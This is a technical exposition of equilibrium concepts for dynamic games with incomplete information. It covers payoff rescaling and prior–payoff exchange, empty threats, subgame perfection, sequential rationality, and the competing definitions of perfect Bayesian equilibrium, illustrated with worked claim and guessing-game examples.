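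Making payoffs depend on types and terminal nodes does not give players any information during the game. But a firm can learn about its rival's costs if its monthly profit depends on them and it sees that profit before setting its next price. The modeller then has to add the profit report to the tree as an observation and divide the information sets accordingly.

The path to a terminal node specifies the players' moves but not their beliefs. Suppose player 1 enjoys being thought Strong, so that a successful claim is worth 1 plus the probability that player 2 then assigns to Strong. If both types always claim, this probability is one half and the leaf (Weak, CG) is worth 1.5 to player 1. If only the Weak type claims, the same leaf is worth 1. The type profile and terminal node are the same in both cases, so no single number $u_1(\text{Weak}, CG)$ is right for both. Guilt about disappointing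 someone and pleasure in surprising them raise the same difficulty. Psychological game theory handles these cases by adding beliefs as an argument of the payoff function.

Payoffs of the form $u_i(t, z)$ can reflect beliefs in two situations. First, a player's own type determines their initial belief about others' types, so $u_i(t, z)$ can depend on that belief. Second, a belief can affect payoffs by changing a player's move. In Spence's model, the employer does best to set the wage equal to the worker's expected productivity, so the worker benefits from being thought productive only through a higher wage, which is part of the path to $z$.

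### Rescaling payoffs for each type

Many different payoff functions describe the same incentives. Let $\alpha_i(t_i)$ be any positive factor that depends only on player $i$'s own type, let $\beta_i(t)$ be any function of the type profile, and replace player $i$'s payoffs with

$$\hat u_i(t, z) = \alpha_i(t_i)\, u_i(t, z) + \beta_i(t).$$

All nodes in $I(t_i)$ have the same $t_i$, so the factor comes out of the sum. The probabilities of the terminal nodes that can follow each node add up to one, so the added term does not depend on how play continues:

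$$\hat V_i(\sigma, \mu \mid I(t_i)) = \alpha_i(t_i)\, V_i(\sigma, \mu \mid I(t_i)) + \sum_{(t, v) \in I(t_i)} \mu(t, v)\, \beta_i(t).$$

When player $i$ compares ways of continuing from $I(t_i)$, the belief $\mu$ and the last sum stay fixed, so the ranking is the same as before. Replacing $\mu$ with $q(t_{-i} \mid t_i)$ in the calculation shows that each type also ranks complete strategies as before.

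The sizes of different types' payoffs are therefore not comparable. If player 2 fights with probability $f$, a Weak player 1 expects $(1 - f) - 2f = 1 - 3f$ from claiming, and so claims when $f$ is below one third. Multiplying all of the Weak type's payoffs by ten leaves this threshold unchanged. In Spence's model, multiplying the worker's payoff by $\theta$ turns $w - e/\theta$ into $\theta w - e$. The original formula can be read as education costing productive workers less, and the new one as education costing everyone the same but productive workers caring more about wages. Every type of worker makes the same choices under both formulas, so those choices can't show which reading is correct.

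The factor must not depend on other players' types. In version B, if both types of player 1 always claim, player 2 expects ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = 1/2 from fighting and 1 from giving way. If we triple player 2's payoffs only when player 1 is Weak, fighting yields 2.5 and giving way yields 2, so player 2 now prefers to fight. Raising the prior probability of Weak to three quarters, with the original payoffs, has the same effect, because fighting then yields 1.25 and giving way yields 1, which are half of 2.5 and 2.

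### Exchanging probabilities for payoffs

In expected payoffs, the prior and the payoff function appear only as the product $q(t)\,u_i(t, z)$. We can therefore change one and compensate with the other. Let $q$ and $q'$ be two priors that give every type profile in $T$ positive probability, and define new payoffs for every player by

$$u'_i(t, z) = \frac{q(t)}{q'(t)}\, u_i(t, z).$$

Then $q'(t)\,u'_i(t, z) = q(t)\,u_i(t, z)$ for all $t$ and $z$, so before types are known, every strategy profile gives each player the same expected payoff as in the original game. The players' best replies, and therefore the Nash equilibria of the expanded tree, are unchanged.

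In version B, suppose we raise the prior probability of Weak from 1/2 to 3/4, so that the probability of Strong falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The factor is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2 for the Strong leaves and (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 for the Weak leaves.

| Leaf | Player 1, prior 1/2 | Player 1, prior 3/4 | Player 2, prior 1/2 | Player 2, prior 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Strong, N) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (Strong, CG) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
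| (Strong, CF) | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| (Weak, N) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4/3 |
| (Weak, CG) | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| (Weak, CF) | −2 | −4/3 | 2 | 4/3 |

If both types claim, player 2's expected payoff is now ¼ × (−2) + ¾ × 4/3 = 1/2 from fighting and ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 2/3 = 1 from giving way. These expected payoffs are the same as in the original game, even though player 2 now thinks a Weak claimant is three times as likely as a Strong one. For player 1, the change only multiplies each type's payoffs by a positive factor.

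At a later information set, expected payoffs may change, but their ranking does not. If only half of the Weak types claim, player 2's belief in Weak after a claim rises from 1/3 under the old prior to 3/5 under the new one. Fighting still yields 0, but giving way yields 6/5 instead of 1. Every continuation payoff at this information set is 6/5 times its old value, because the original game reaches the set with probability 3/4 and the new one with probability 5/8.

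If the strategies never reach an information set, Bayes' rule does not determine the belief there, so we have to adjust that belief separately by multiplying the weight on each node $(t, v)$ by $q'(t)/q(t)$ and rescaling. Suppose neither type claims. In the original version B, player 2 would fight an unexpected claim only if the probability of Weak were at least 2/3 (odds of two to one). In the rewritten game the threshold is 6/7 (six to one), so keeping the old belief with the new payoffs could change player 2's best move.

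Bergemann and colleagues use the same exchange to remove correlation between types. In their example, a pair of low signals and a pair of high signals each have probability 5/18, and each mixed pair has probability 2/9. They change the probability of every pair to 1/4 and the object's values from 18, 45 and 72 to 20, 40 and 80. The signals are now independent, but each product of probability and value is the same as before. The same method also works for Battigalli's three-card poker game. We can give all nine combinations of cards probability 1/9, set every payoff to zero in the three impossible ones and multiply the payoffs in the other six by 3/2. The cards are then independent, and each pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs as in the original game.

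Myerson's account of equivalent Bayesian games combines this exchange with the rescaling for each type. In the notation used here, two games with the same players, types and tree are equivalent if, for each player $i$, there are a positive factor $\alpha_i(t_i)$ and a function $\beta_i(t)$ such that

$$q'(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\, u'_i(t, z) = \alpha_i(t_i)\, q(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\, u_i(t, z) + \beta_i(t) \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } z.$$

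With the prior fixed, the condition reduces to the rescaling for each type, up to a relabelling of $\beta_i$. Setting $\beta_i = 0$ and $\alpha_i(t_i) = q(t_i)/q'(t_i)$ gives the change of prior. The condition uses each player's own beliefs, so it also applies when players disagree about the prior.

Myerson also uses the idea in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984), which extends John Nash's bargaining solution to players with private types. One of the three axioms that characterise the extension is a "probability-invariance axiom". In Myerson's *Dual Reduction of Bayesian Games*, a mediator asks players for their types and recommends actions. The prior and the payoffs again appear only as a product in the conditions under which players are willing to report honestly and follow the recommendations.

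### What choices can reveal

Choices alone therefore cannot show whether player 2 thinks Weak claimants are common or merely has more at stake when facing them. A bet seems to offer a way out. Suppose player 2 can buy, for a price $p$, a ticket that pays 1 if player 1 is Weak. With a prior of one half and money worth the same in either case, player 2 buys when $p$ is below one half. But the rewritten game gives the same answer, provided that we rescale the value of money as well. A unit of money is then worth 2 when player 1 is Strong and 2/3 when player 1 is Weak, and the ticket is worth buying when

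$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times (1 - p) > \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 \times p,$$

which again means that $p$ is below one half. The bet reveals player 2's probability only if we assume that the value of money does not depend on player 1's type. This assumption is often reasonable for small sums, but the bet itself cannot test it.

Bergemann and colleagues also ask which differences between types can affect behaviour. They call two types strategically distinguishable if there is a finite game in which no action is an equilibrium choice for both. In the version published in 2017, they show that two types are distinguishable exactly when their hierarchies of preferences differ. In the auction example, such a hierarchy starts with what a type would pay for the object outright, followed by what it would pay if the other player's outright valuation were a given amount, and so on.

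Suppose the object is worth an extra 30 to any player with a low signal. A low type now values it at 5/9 × 48 + 4/9 × 75 = 60, and a high type at 4/9 × 45 + 5/9 × 72 = 60. Both types have the same outright valuation and are certain that the other player has it too. Their hierarchies are therefore identical, so the two types are not strategically distinguishable.

The two types still behave differently in some equilibria. In one game, each player either stays out or pays 1 to enter, and a player who enters alone pays another 72 for the object. In one equilibrium, only low types enter. A low type enters alone with probability 4/9 and then gains 75 − 72 = 3, so the expected gain of 4/3 exceeds the entry fee. A high type who entered would get the object only against another high type, when it is worth exactly 72, and so would lose the fee. In another equilibrium, both types stay out.

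## Why is Bayesian Nash equilibrium not enough?

Bayesian Nash equilibrium is defined for players who all choose at once, but it applies to a sequential game if we treat each complete plan as a single action. Before chance draws the types, every player chooses a pure strategy for the expanded tree, with one move for each pair of a type and an information set. Each combination of plans $\sigma$ gives each player $i$ an expected payoff $U_i(\sigma)$, and the table of these payoffs is the strategic form of the game. Battigalli notes in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* that the Nash equilibria of this table are the Bayesian equilibria of the sequential game.

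The table below is the strategic form of version A of the claim example. Each cell gives player 1's expected payoff, then player 2's.

| Player 1's plan | Player 2 would fight | Player 2 would give way |
|---|---|---|
| Neither type claims | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Only Strong claims | −½, ½ | ½, 1½ |
| Only Weak claims | −1, 1 | ½, 1½ |
| Both types claim | −1½, −½ | 1, 1 |

For example, if only the Strong type claims and player 2 fights, play ends half the time at (Strong, CF), where both players get −1, and half the time at (Weak, N), where player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 2. Their average payoffs are −½ and ½.

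The table has two equilibria in pure strategies. In the first, both types claim and player 2 gives way. In the second, neither type claims and player 2 would fight a claim. Player 1 gets 0 in the second equilibrium and would get less from any plan that includes a claim, while player 2 gets 2 whether it plans to fight or give way. If player 2 would instead fight with probability $f$, a claim gives the Strong type an expected payoff of $1 - 2f$ and the Weak type $1 - 3f$, so any $f$ of at least one half deters both.

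Strategic forms are rarely this small. A player with ten types and three information sets per type, each with two moves, has $2^{30}$ plans, more than a billion.

### Empty threats

The equilibrium without claims is hard to believe. If a claim came anyway in version A, player 2 would do better by giving way against either type, so they would give way whatever they believed about the claimant. Their plan to fight is an empty threat because they would not want to carry it out.

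The strategic form does not show this because it omits when players decide. If player 2 had to give guards irrevocable orders before learning whether there was a claim, the table would be the same. In that game, an order to fight would not reduce player 2's payoff as long as no claim came. In the claim example, player 2 decides after seeing the claim, when fighting does reduce player 2's payoff.

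We can see where the test fails by splitting a player's expected payoff into two parts. Let $P_\sigma(I(t_i))$ be the probability that play reaches the information set $I(t_i)$, and let $R_i$ be the part of the expected payoff that comes from paths that miss it. Then, with beliefs $\mu$ from Bayes' rule wherever it applies,

$$U_i(\sigma) = P_\sigma(I(t_i))\, V_i(\sigma, \mu \mid I(t_i)) + R_i.$$

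Changing player $i$'s moves at $I(t_i)$ and afterwards affects only $V_i$. If $I(t_i)$ is on the path, it is reached with positive probability, so an equilibrium strategy must maximize $V_i$. Off the path, that probability is zero, and player $i$ can plan anything there without changing $U_i$. In the claim example, $U_2 = rV_2 + 2(1 - r)$, where $r$ is the probability of a claim. When $r = 0$, player 2 gets 2 with any plan, even though player 2's plan is what keeps player 1 from claiming.

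### Why subgame perfection does not help

Selten proposed subgame perfection in 1965 to rule out empty threats. A subgame is a part of the tree that could be played as a separate game. It starts at a decision node that is alone in its information set, contains everything that follows, and does not split any information set. A strategy profile is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play does not reach.

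This works well when the informed player moves last. In a game from Magazinnik's *Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information*, country A decides whether to start a conflict with country B, which then acquiesces or escalates. War would do B great harm with probability $p$ and little harm otherwise, and only B knows which.

| Path of play | A's payoff | B's payoff if war is costly | B's payoff if war is cheap |
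|---|---|---|---|
| A does not start a conflict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A starts one, B acquiesces | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| A starts one, B escalates | −8 | −8 | −3 |

When B moves, it knows the cost of war and what A has done, so each of its decision nodes starts a subgame. B acquiesces if war is costly and escalates if war is cheap. Starting a conflict is therefore worth $4p - 8(1 - p) = 12p - 8$ to A, which is positive when $p$ exceeds two thirds. Now let $p$ be three quarters, and suppose B threatens to escalate in both cases. If A believes the threat, it stays quiet, and the result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. But this equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because in the subgame where war is costly, escalating gives B −8 and acquiescing gives it −4.

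In the claim example, the informed player moves first. The node (Strong, C) cannot start a subgame because it shares an information set with (Weak, C). Player 1's node (Strong, start) is alone in its information set, but the tree below it contains (Strong, C) without (Weak, C), so that node cannot start a subgame either. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Bayesian Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, including the one with the empty threat.

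In the lecture notes *Game Theory*, Manea (2010) concludes that subgame perfection "has no bite" in multistage games where payoffs depend on types drawn at the start. This is slightly too strong, as country B's case shows. In an expanded tree with several possible type profiles, a smaller subgame can begin only where every player who still has to move knows the whole type profile. Most games with private types never reach such a point, since even the last player to move usually does not know everyone else's type.

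*Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) contains a game similar to version A. A firm that is Weak or Strong with equal probability decides whether to enter a market. The incumbent gets 50 from colluding with an entrant, 0 from fighting a Strong one and 1 from fighting a Weak one. As in version A, the equilibrium in which the firm stays out and the incumbent would fight entry is subgame perfect, which Rasmusen describes as escaping "elimination by a technicality".

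Hidden moves cause the same problem even without private types. In another of Magazinnik's games, player 1 can send a small fleet, a big fleet or no fleet against player 2's island. Player 2 can see that ships are coming but not how many. Player 2 does better by not resisting, whichever fleet is coming, yet it is subgame perfect for player 1 to send no fleet and player 2 to plan to resist. Selten returned to the problem in 1975 in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he conceded that it had been premature to call the earlier concept "perfect".

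### Beliefs and sequential rationality

Subgame perfection provides no way to evaluate a decision at an information set with several nodes. Player 2 cannot calculate the value of fighting after a claim without a probability that the claimant is Weak. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore made beliefs part of the equilibrium. Their candidate for an equilibrium is an assessment $(\sigma, \mu)$, where $\sigma$ is a behaviour strategy profile and $\mu$ is a belief system that gives a probability distribution over the nodes of every information set, on or off the path.

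An assessment is sequentially rational if, for every player $i$, every information set $I(t_i)$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma'_i$,

$$V_i(\sigma, \mu \mid I(t_i)) \geq V_i\big((\sigma'_i, \sigma_{-i}), \mu \mid I(t_i)\big).$$

Here $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the other players' strategies. Given the belief at $I(t_i)$, the comparison shows whether player $i$ could do better from that point on. It applies even if play never reaches that information set, so a player can no longer plan a bad move there just because the move will never be made.

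This requirement alone removes the empty threat in version A. After a claim, player 2 must assign some probability $w$ to the claimant being Weak, and giving way is better for every $w$. But in version B, player 2 is willing to fight when $w$ is at least two thirds, the threshold from the previous section.

### Checking one deviation at a time

The alternative strategy $\sigma'_i$ may differ from $\sigma_i$ at many information sets, so checking sequential rationality directly can be laborious. The one-deviation principle reduces the work. If a player cannot gain at any information set by changing only the move there, they cannot gain by changing several moves together. But the principle holds only if the player's beliefs at different information sets are compatible with one another.

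A game from Battigalli's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* shows what can go wrong with Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Player 1, whose type is $\theta'$ or $\theta''$, either leaves and gets 1 or stays. If player 1 stays, player 2 can stop the game or continue and guess player 1's type. If player 2 stops, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 1. If player 2 guesses, player 2 gets 3 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one.

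Suppose both types leave. Player 2 plans to stop if player 1 stays, and to guess $\theta''$ if the game continues anyway. Suppose also that player 2's beliefs are contradictory, with player 2 certain of $\theta'$ on seeing player 1 stay but certain of $\theta''$ after continuing. Player 2 cannot gain by changing only one move. At the guessing stage, $\theta''$ is the best guess given the belief there. At the earlier stage, continuing would lead to the guess $\theta''$, which player 2 then believes is wrong, so it would yield 0 instead of the 1 from stopping. But changing both moves, by continuing and then guessing $\theta'$, is worth 3 under the earlier belief. No plan is sequentially rational with these beliefs, because the earlier one requires the guess $\theta'$ and the later one requires $\theta''$.

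Player 2's belief changed even though only player 2 had moved in between. The condition that rules this out applies whenever one of a player's information sets follows another. If the player can get from the first set to the second with positive probability, given the belief at the first and the other players' strategies, then the belief at the second must follow from that belief and those strategies by Bayes' rule. In the guessing game, player 2 must therefore have the same belief before and after continuing.

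To see why this is sufficient, suppose some combination of changes makes a player better off at an information set $I$. We can undo these changes one at a time, starting with the last. Because the beliefs fit together, the value of a plan at $I$ is an average of its values at the later information sets, calculated with the beliefs the player holds there. At the last changed set, the original move is at least as good as the new one, so restoring it does not lower the value at $I$. Repeating this step leaves only the change at $I$, which must still be profitable. This contradicts the assumption that no single change is profitable.

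Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth proved a version of the principle under a condition of this kind, now known as preconsistency, in *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*. Perea then weakened the condition to "updating consistency" in *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (2002). Updating consistency is both necessary and sufficient for the principle to hold for all possible payoffs at the terminal nodes. It holds automatically when no player moves more than once on any path, as in the claim example.

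The principle means we only need to compare single moves. In *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024) write the test as two conditions for each information set. No move may yield more than the player's strategy yields there, and every move the strategy uses with positive probability must yield exactly as much as the strategy.

### Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium

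Sequential rationality does not restrict what a player believes, so we also need a condition linking beliefs to strategies. The minimal condition is that beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it is defined. An assessment is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium if it is sequentially rational and its beliefs follow Bayes' rule at every information set on the path, giving each node $(t, v)$ a probability proportional to $q(t)\, \pi_\sigma(v \mid t)$. Off the path, these products are all zero and any belief is allowed. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, calls this condition on beliefs weak consistency. Bonanno's *Game Theory* calls the equilibrium a weak sequential equilibrium and shows that every finite game has at least one, possibly with randomisation. The strategies in a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium always form a Nash equilibrium.

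Version A has only one such equilibrium. Player 2 gives way after a claim under any belief, so both types claim, and $w$ equals the prior of one half by Bayes' rule.

The same behaviour is an equilibrium in version B, because a belief of one half is below the threshold of two thirds. But version B also has a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which neither type claims and player 2 would fight, provided that $w$ is at least two thirds. Bayes' rule does not restrict $w$ here, because neither type claims in equilibrium. If $w$ is exactly two thirds, player 2 is indifferent, and fighting with any probability of at least one half is enough to deter both types.

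Version B has no other equilibria. The Weak type claims only if player 2 fights with probability at most one third, and in that case the Strong type always claims. So if either type ever claims, a claimant is Weak with probability at most one half. Player 2 therefore gives way, and both types claim.

The equilibrium without claims holds only if player 2 treats an unexpected claim as evidence of weakness and raises the probability of Weak from one half to at least two thirds. The definition doesn't require any reason for this change in belief. Rasmusen finds the same defect when the incumbent's payoff from fighting a Weak entrant rises from 1 to 60. With the prior of one half, fighting yields 30, less than the 50 from colluding. If the incumbent believes that an unexpected entrant is Weak with probability 0.9, fighting yields 54, so the incumbent would fight and both types stay out. Rasmusen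 asks why Weak firms should enter by mistake nine times as often as Strong ones.

Milchtaich's more general objection is that an equilibrium strategy has to be optimal, but a modeller can often choose an off-path belief simply because it supports the desired strategy. Such a belief is hard to defend as part of a self-enforcing convention, since the players never reach the point where they would use it.

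Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium can even permit behaviour that subgame perfection excludes. In an example from Bonanno, player 1 chooses among a, b and c. After c, player 2 chooses d or e, and player 3 then chooses h or k without having seen player 2's move. Player 3 gets 3 from h after d, 0 from h after e, and 1 from k in either case. In one weak equilibrium, player 1 chooses b, player 2 would choose e, and player 3 would choose h, convinced that player 2 had chosen d. Player 3's belief contradicts player 2's strategy, but the definition allows it because play never reaches player 3. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because player 2's node after c starts a proper subgame, where h is not a best reply to e. Player 3's false belief also affects player 1, who gets 0 from b but would get 1 from c if player 3 chose k. Stronger versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium exclude this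 equilibrium by extending Bayes' rule to information sets off the equilibrium path.

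## What does perfect Bayesian equilibrium require when moves are observed?

The best-known extension of Bayes' rule beyond the equilibrium path comes from Fudenberg and Tirole's *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (1991), which defines perfect Bayesian equilibrium for finite games with observed actions and independent types. According to Watson's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2025), this definition restricts updating in three ways. After each round, beliefs about player $i$'s type may depend only on what happened before the round and on what player $i$ did in it. Beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and beliefs about different players must remain independent. Manea also lists the requirement that any two players hold the same belief about a third. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* places the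 concept between the weak version in the previous section and Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium.

Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook states the definition as four conditions, which Peck's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* reproduces. Let a history $h$ be the list of all moves in the rounds played so far, and let $a$ be the list of moves in the current round, where $a_i$ is player $i$'s move. The definition assumes that all players other than $i$ share a single belief about player $i$'s type, and $\mu_i(t_i \mid h)$ is the probability they assign to type $t_i$ after history $h$.

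### The four conditions

Sequential rationality means that at every history, each type of each player who moves there does as well as possible from that point on. The expected payoff of type $t_i$ at $h$ is

$$V_i(\sigma, \mu \mid t_i, h) = \sum_{t_{-i}} \Big( \prod_{j \neq i} \mu_j(t_j \mid h) \Big) \sum_z \pi_\sigma(z \mid t, h)\, u_i(t, z),$$

where $\pi_\sigma(z \mid t, h)$ is the probability that play ends at $z$ once it has reached $h$. No other strategy for player $i$ may give a higher value. This applies even to a type that the others have ruled out at $h$. Such a type still needs a sensible plan there, because without one we could not calculate what it would have gained by coming to $h$ in the first place.

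Beliefs must also start from the prior:

$$\mu_i(t_i \mid \varnothing) = p_i(t_i),$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty history at the start of the game. In the claim example, player 2 has to begin by giving Weak a probability of one half.

Osborne and Rubinstein call their third condition "action-determined beliefs". If player $i$ does not move at $h$, then beliefs about player $i$ stay as they were. If player $i$ does move, only player $i$'s own move can change them:

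$$\mu_i(\cdot \mid h, a) = \mu_i(\cdot \mid h, a') \quad \text{whenever } a_i = a'_i.$$

The claim example can be extended by giving player 2 a second neighbour, player 3, who is also privately Strong or Weak. Players 1 and 3 decide at the same time whether to claim a field, and each has a different field to claim. If both claim, player 2 must hold the same belief about player 1 as if only player 1 had claimed. Player 3 does not know player 1's type, so player 3's move is no evidence about it. Peck sums this up as "You can't signal what you don't know." The argument depends on independent types. If neighbours tended to be equally strong, player 3's claim would be evidence about player 3's type, and therefore about player 1's.

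The last condition is Bayes' rule. Suppose that at least one type of player $i$ that the others still consider possible at $h$ would choose $a_i$ with positive probability. Then

$$\mu_i(t_i \mid h, a) = \frac{\sigma_i(a_i \mid t_i, h)\, \mu_i(t_i \mid h)}{\sum_{t'_i} \sigma_i(a_i \mid t'_i, h)\, \mu_i(t'_i \mid h)}.$$

The calculation starts from the belief at $h$ and not from the prior, so it also works after an earlier surprise. Suppose neither type was supposed to claim in version B, and player 2 reacts to an unexpected claim by believing that player 1 is Weak with probability two thirds. Now add a step in which player 1 can drive cattle onto the land before player 2 decides. If the Strong type's strategy is always to do so after a claim, and the Weak type's is to do so half the time, then the arrival of the cattle must lower the probability of Weak to

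$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 + 1 \times \tfrac13} = \frac12.$$

A weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium would allow any belief here, since the whole branch after a claim is off the path.

If player 1 instead took an action that neither type's strategy allowed, the denominator in Bayes' rule would be zero. Player 2 would then form a new belief and update from it until player 1 again took an action that the strategies ruled out.

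If perfect Bayesian equilibrium also required that players never again assign positive probability to a type they have ruled out, some games would have no equilibrium, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2024) point out in *Corrections and updates for first printing*. In a small example, player 1 is type A or type B with equal probability and goes left or right. Going right ends the game. After going left, she can stop or go on. If she goes on, player 2 guesses her type and gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

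| Path of play | Player 1's payoff if A | Player 1's payoff if B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Left, then stop | 1 | 0 |
| Left, go on, player 2 guesses A | 0 | 2 |
| Left, go on, player 2 guesses B | 0 | 0 |

Type A goes left and stops, whatever player 2 would do. If type B ever went left and on in equilibrium, she would be the only type to do so. Player 2 would then guess B, and she would get 0 instead of the 1 she gets by going right. Type B therefore always goes right in equilibrium, so after seeing player 1 go left, player 2 is certain that player 1 is type A. But if player 2 stayed certain after player 1 went on, player 2 would guess A, and type B could earn 2 by going left and on. To deter type B, player 2 must guess B with probability at least one half. Player 2 must therefore assign a probability of at least one half to type B after player 1 goes on, despite having ruled out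 that type one move earlier.

### Why beliefs about several players form a product

The formula for $V_i$ multiplies the beliefs about the other players together, which is correct at the start because the types are independent. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) also writes a player's initial belief about the others as the product of the separate distributions of their types.

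The product form also survives updating. Suppose player $i$'s belief about the others at $h$ is a product, and the players then make the moves $a$. Given their types and the history, players randomise independently, so the probability of their moves is a product too. Applying Bayes' rule to all the others' types at once gives

$$\frac{\prod_{j \neq i} \sigma_j(a_j \mid t_j, h)\, \mu_j(t_j \mid h)}{\sum_{t'_{-i}} \prod_{j \neq i} \sigma_j(a_j \mid t'_j, h)\, \mu_j(t'_j \mid h)} = \prod_{j \neq i} \frac{\sigma_j(a_j \mid t_j, h)\, \mu_j(t_j \mid h)}{\sum_{t'_j} \sigma_j(a_j \mid t'_j, h)\, \mu_j(t'_j \mid h)}.$$

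The two sides are equal because the denominator sums over every combination of types, so it factors into a product of separate sums, one for each player. Each factor on the right is the belief about one player, updated on that player's move alone. So if the belief is a product before the round, it is still a product after that round and every later one.

Suppose two neighbours may claim, and each is independently Weak with probability 1/2 and Strong otherwise. Strong types always claim, and Weak types claim half the time. If both neighbours claim, player 2 believes each is Weak with probability 1/3, so both are Weak with probability 1/9 and both are Strong with probability 4/9.

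The factors matter most when one player does something unexpected. Suppose player 1 behaves as before, but neither type of player 3 is supposed to claim. If both neighbours claim anyway, the left-hand side of the equation is zero divided by zero, so Bayes' rule for both types together determines nothing. A weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium would then let player 2 be certain that player 1 is Weak. On the right-hand side, only player 3's factor is undefined. Osborne and Rubinstein's conditions still require player 2 to believe that player 1 is Weak with probability one third, and leave only the belief about player 3 open. Player 2 also cannot conclude that the neighbours are the same type, because the beliefs about them must stay independent. Sequential equilibrium produces beliefs of the same product form, by a proposition that Peck quotes from the textbook.

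### A minimal definition

Battigalli argues that no version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium has won general acceptance, although many applied papers use the term as if it had one meaning. In his account, game theorists wanted to require more than Bayes' rule, for example that players interpret the same evidence in the same way, but often did not state these extra assumptions precisely. He therefore begins with a minimal definition and treats the extra assumptions as optional.

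In the minimal definition, every type of every player has its own beliefs. Let $b_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i, h)$ be the probability that type $t_i$ assigns at $h$ to the others having types $t_{-i}$, and let $\sigma_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid t_{-i}, h)$ be the probability that those types make the moves $a_{-i}$. Type $t_i$ then expects these moves with probability

$$P_i(a_{-i} \mid t_i, h) = \sum_{t_{-i}} \sigma_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid t_{-i}, h)\, b_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i, h).$$

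Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito call the beliefs Bayes consistent if, at every history and for every list of moves $a$,

$$b_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i, h, a)\, P_i(a_{-i} \mid t_i, h) = \sigma_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid t_{-i}, h)\, b_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i, h).$$

When $P_i$ is positive, dividing by it gives Bayes' rule. When $P_i$ is zero, both sides are zero and the new belief can be anything. Player $i$'s own move does not appear on the right-hand side, so as long as the others' moves were not a surprise, that move cannot change player $i$'s beliefs about the others. This holds even if player $i$ did not plan the move. In his slides, Battigalli extends the rule to surprises, so that the belief player $i$ forms after an unexpected move by someone else cannot depend on what player $i$ did in the same round.

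An assessment is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in this minimal sense if it is Bayes consistent and each type's strategy is optimal at every history, given that type's beliefs. In other words, for every history $h$, the strategies must form a Bayesian equilibrium of the game that starts at $h$ with the beliefs at $h$ as its initial beliefs. The definition thus extends subgame perfection to games whose only subgame is the whole game.

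Bayes consistency rules out the contradictory beliefs in the previous section's guessing game, where player 2 changed their mind after their own move. It also ensures that the one-deviation principle holds. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito consider some textbook definitions seriously flawed because they don't require Bayes consistency from every history onwards. The minimal definition doesn't need independent types or a shared prior, so it covers more games than Osborne and Rubinstein's.

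### What the optional conditions add

Battigalli lists two conditions that we can add to the minimal definition. The common-beliefs condition requires players who start with the same beliefs and see the same things to hold the same beliefs afterwards, even after an unexpected move. The independent-updating condition requires that one player's move not change beliefs about another player's type. Osborne and Rubinstein's definition includes both, since it gives all the other players the same belief about player $i$ and requires action-determined beliefs, which are a form of independent updating.

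Battigalli's example adds a third player to the guessing game. Player 1's type is $\theta'$ or $\theta''$ with equal probability, and players 2 and 3 have no private information. As before, player 1 leaves or stays and player 2 stops or continues, but player 3 now makes the guess. Players 2 and 3 each get 2 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Player 2 gets 1 from stopping.

Suppose both types of player 1 leave. If player 1 stays anyway, Bayes' rule does not determine what the others believe. The minimal definition allows player 2 to become certain of $\theta'$ and player 3 to become certain of $\theta''$. Player 3 would guess $\theta''$, which player 2 thinks is wrong, so player 2 stops. Players 2 and 3 fail to cooperate because they disagree about the type, even though they started with the same beliefs, saw the same move and want the same thing.

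Now suppose that they must agree, and let $x$ be the probability that both assign to $\theta'$ when player 1 stays and player 2 continues. Player 3 guesses the more likely type, so continuing is worth $2\max(x, 1 - x)$ to player 2. This is at least 1, which means stopping can be optimal only if $x = 1/2$.

The common-beliefs condition is enough for this result if it applies after every move. By Bayes consistency, player 2's belief cannot change when player 2 continues, so player 3, who has seen the same moves, must still share it. In his slides, Battigalli applies the condition only right after player 1 stays, and uses independent updating to keep player 3's belief the same when player 2 continues. Independent updating alone is not enough, because player 3 might disagree with player 2 as soon as player 1 stays.

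The disagreement can also change what player 1 does. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito do not specify player 1's payoffs. Suppose player 1 gets 1 from leaving, 0 from staying if player 2 stops, and 2 from staying if player 2 continues. Suppose also that player 2's payoff for stopping is reduced to 0.9, so that indifference at $x = \tfrac12$ does not matter. Under the minimal definition, both types of player 1 may leave, because they expect the other two players to disagree if they stay. With both conditions added, player 2 continues whatever the shared belief is, so both types stay.

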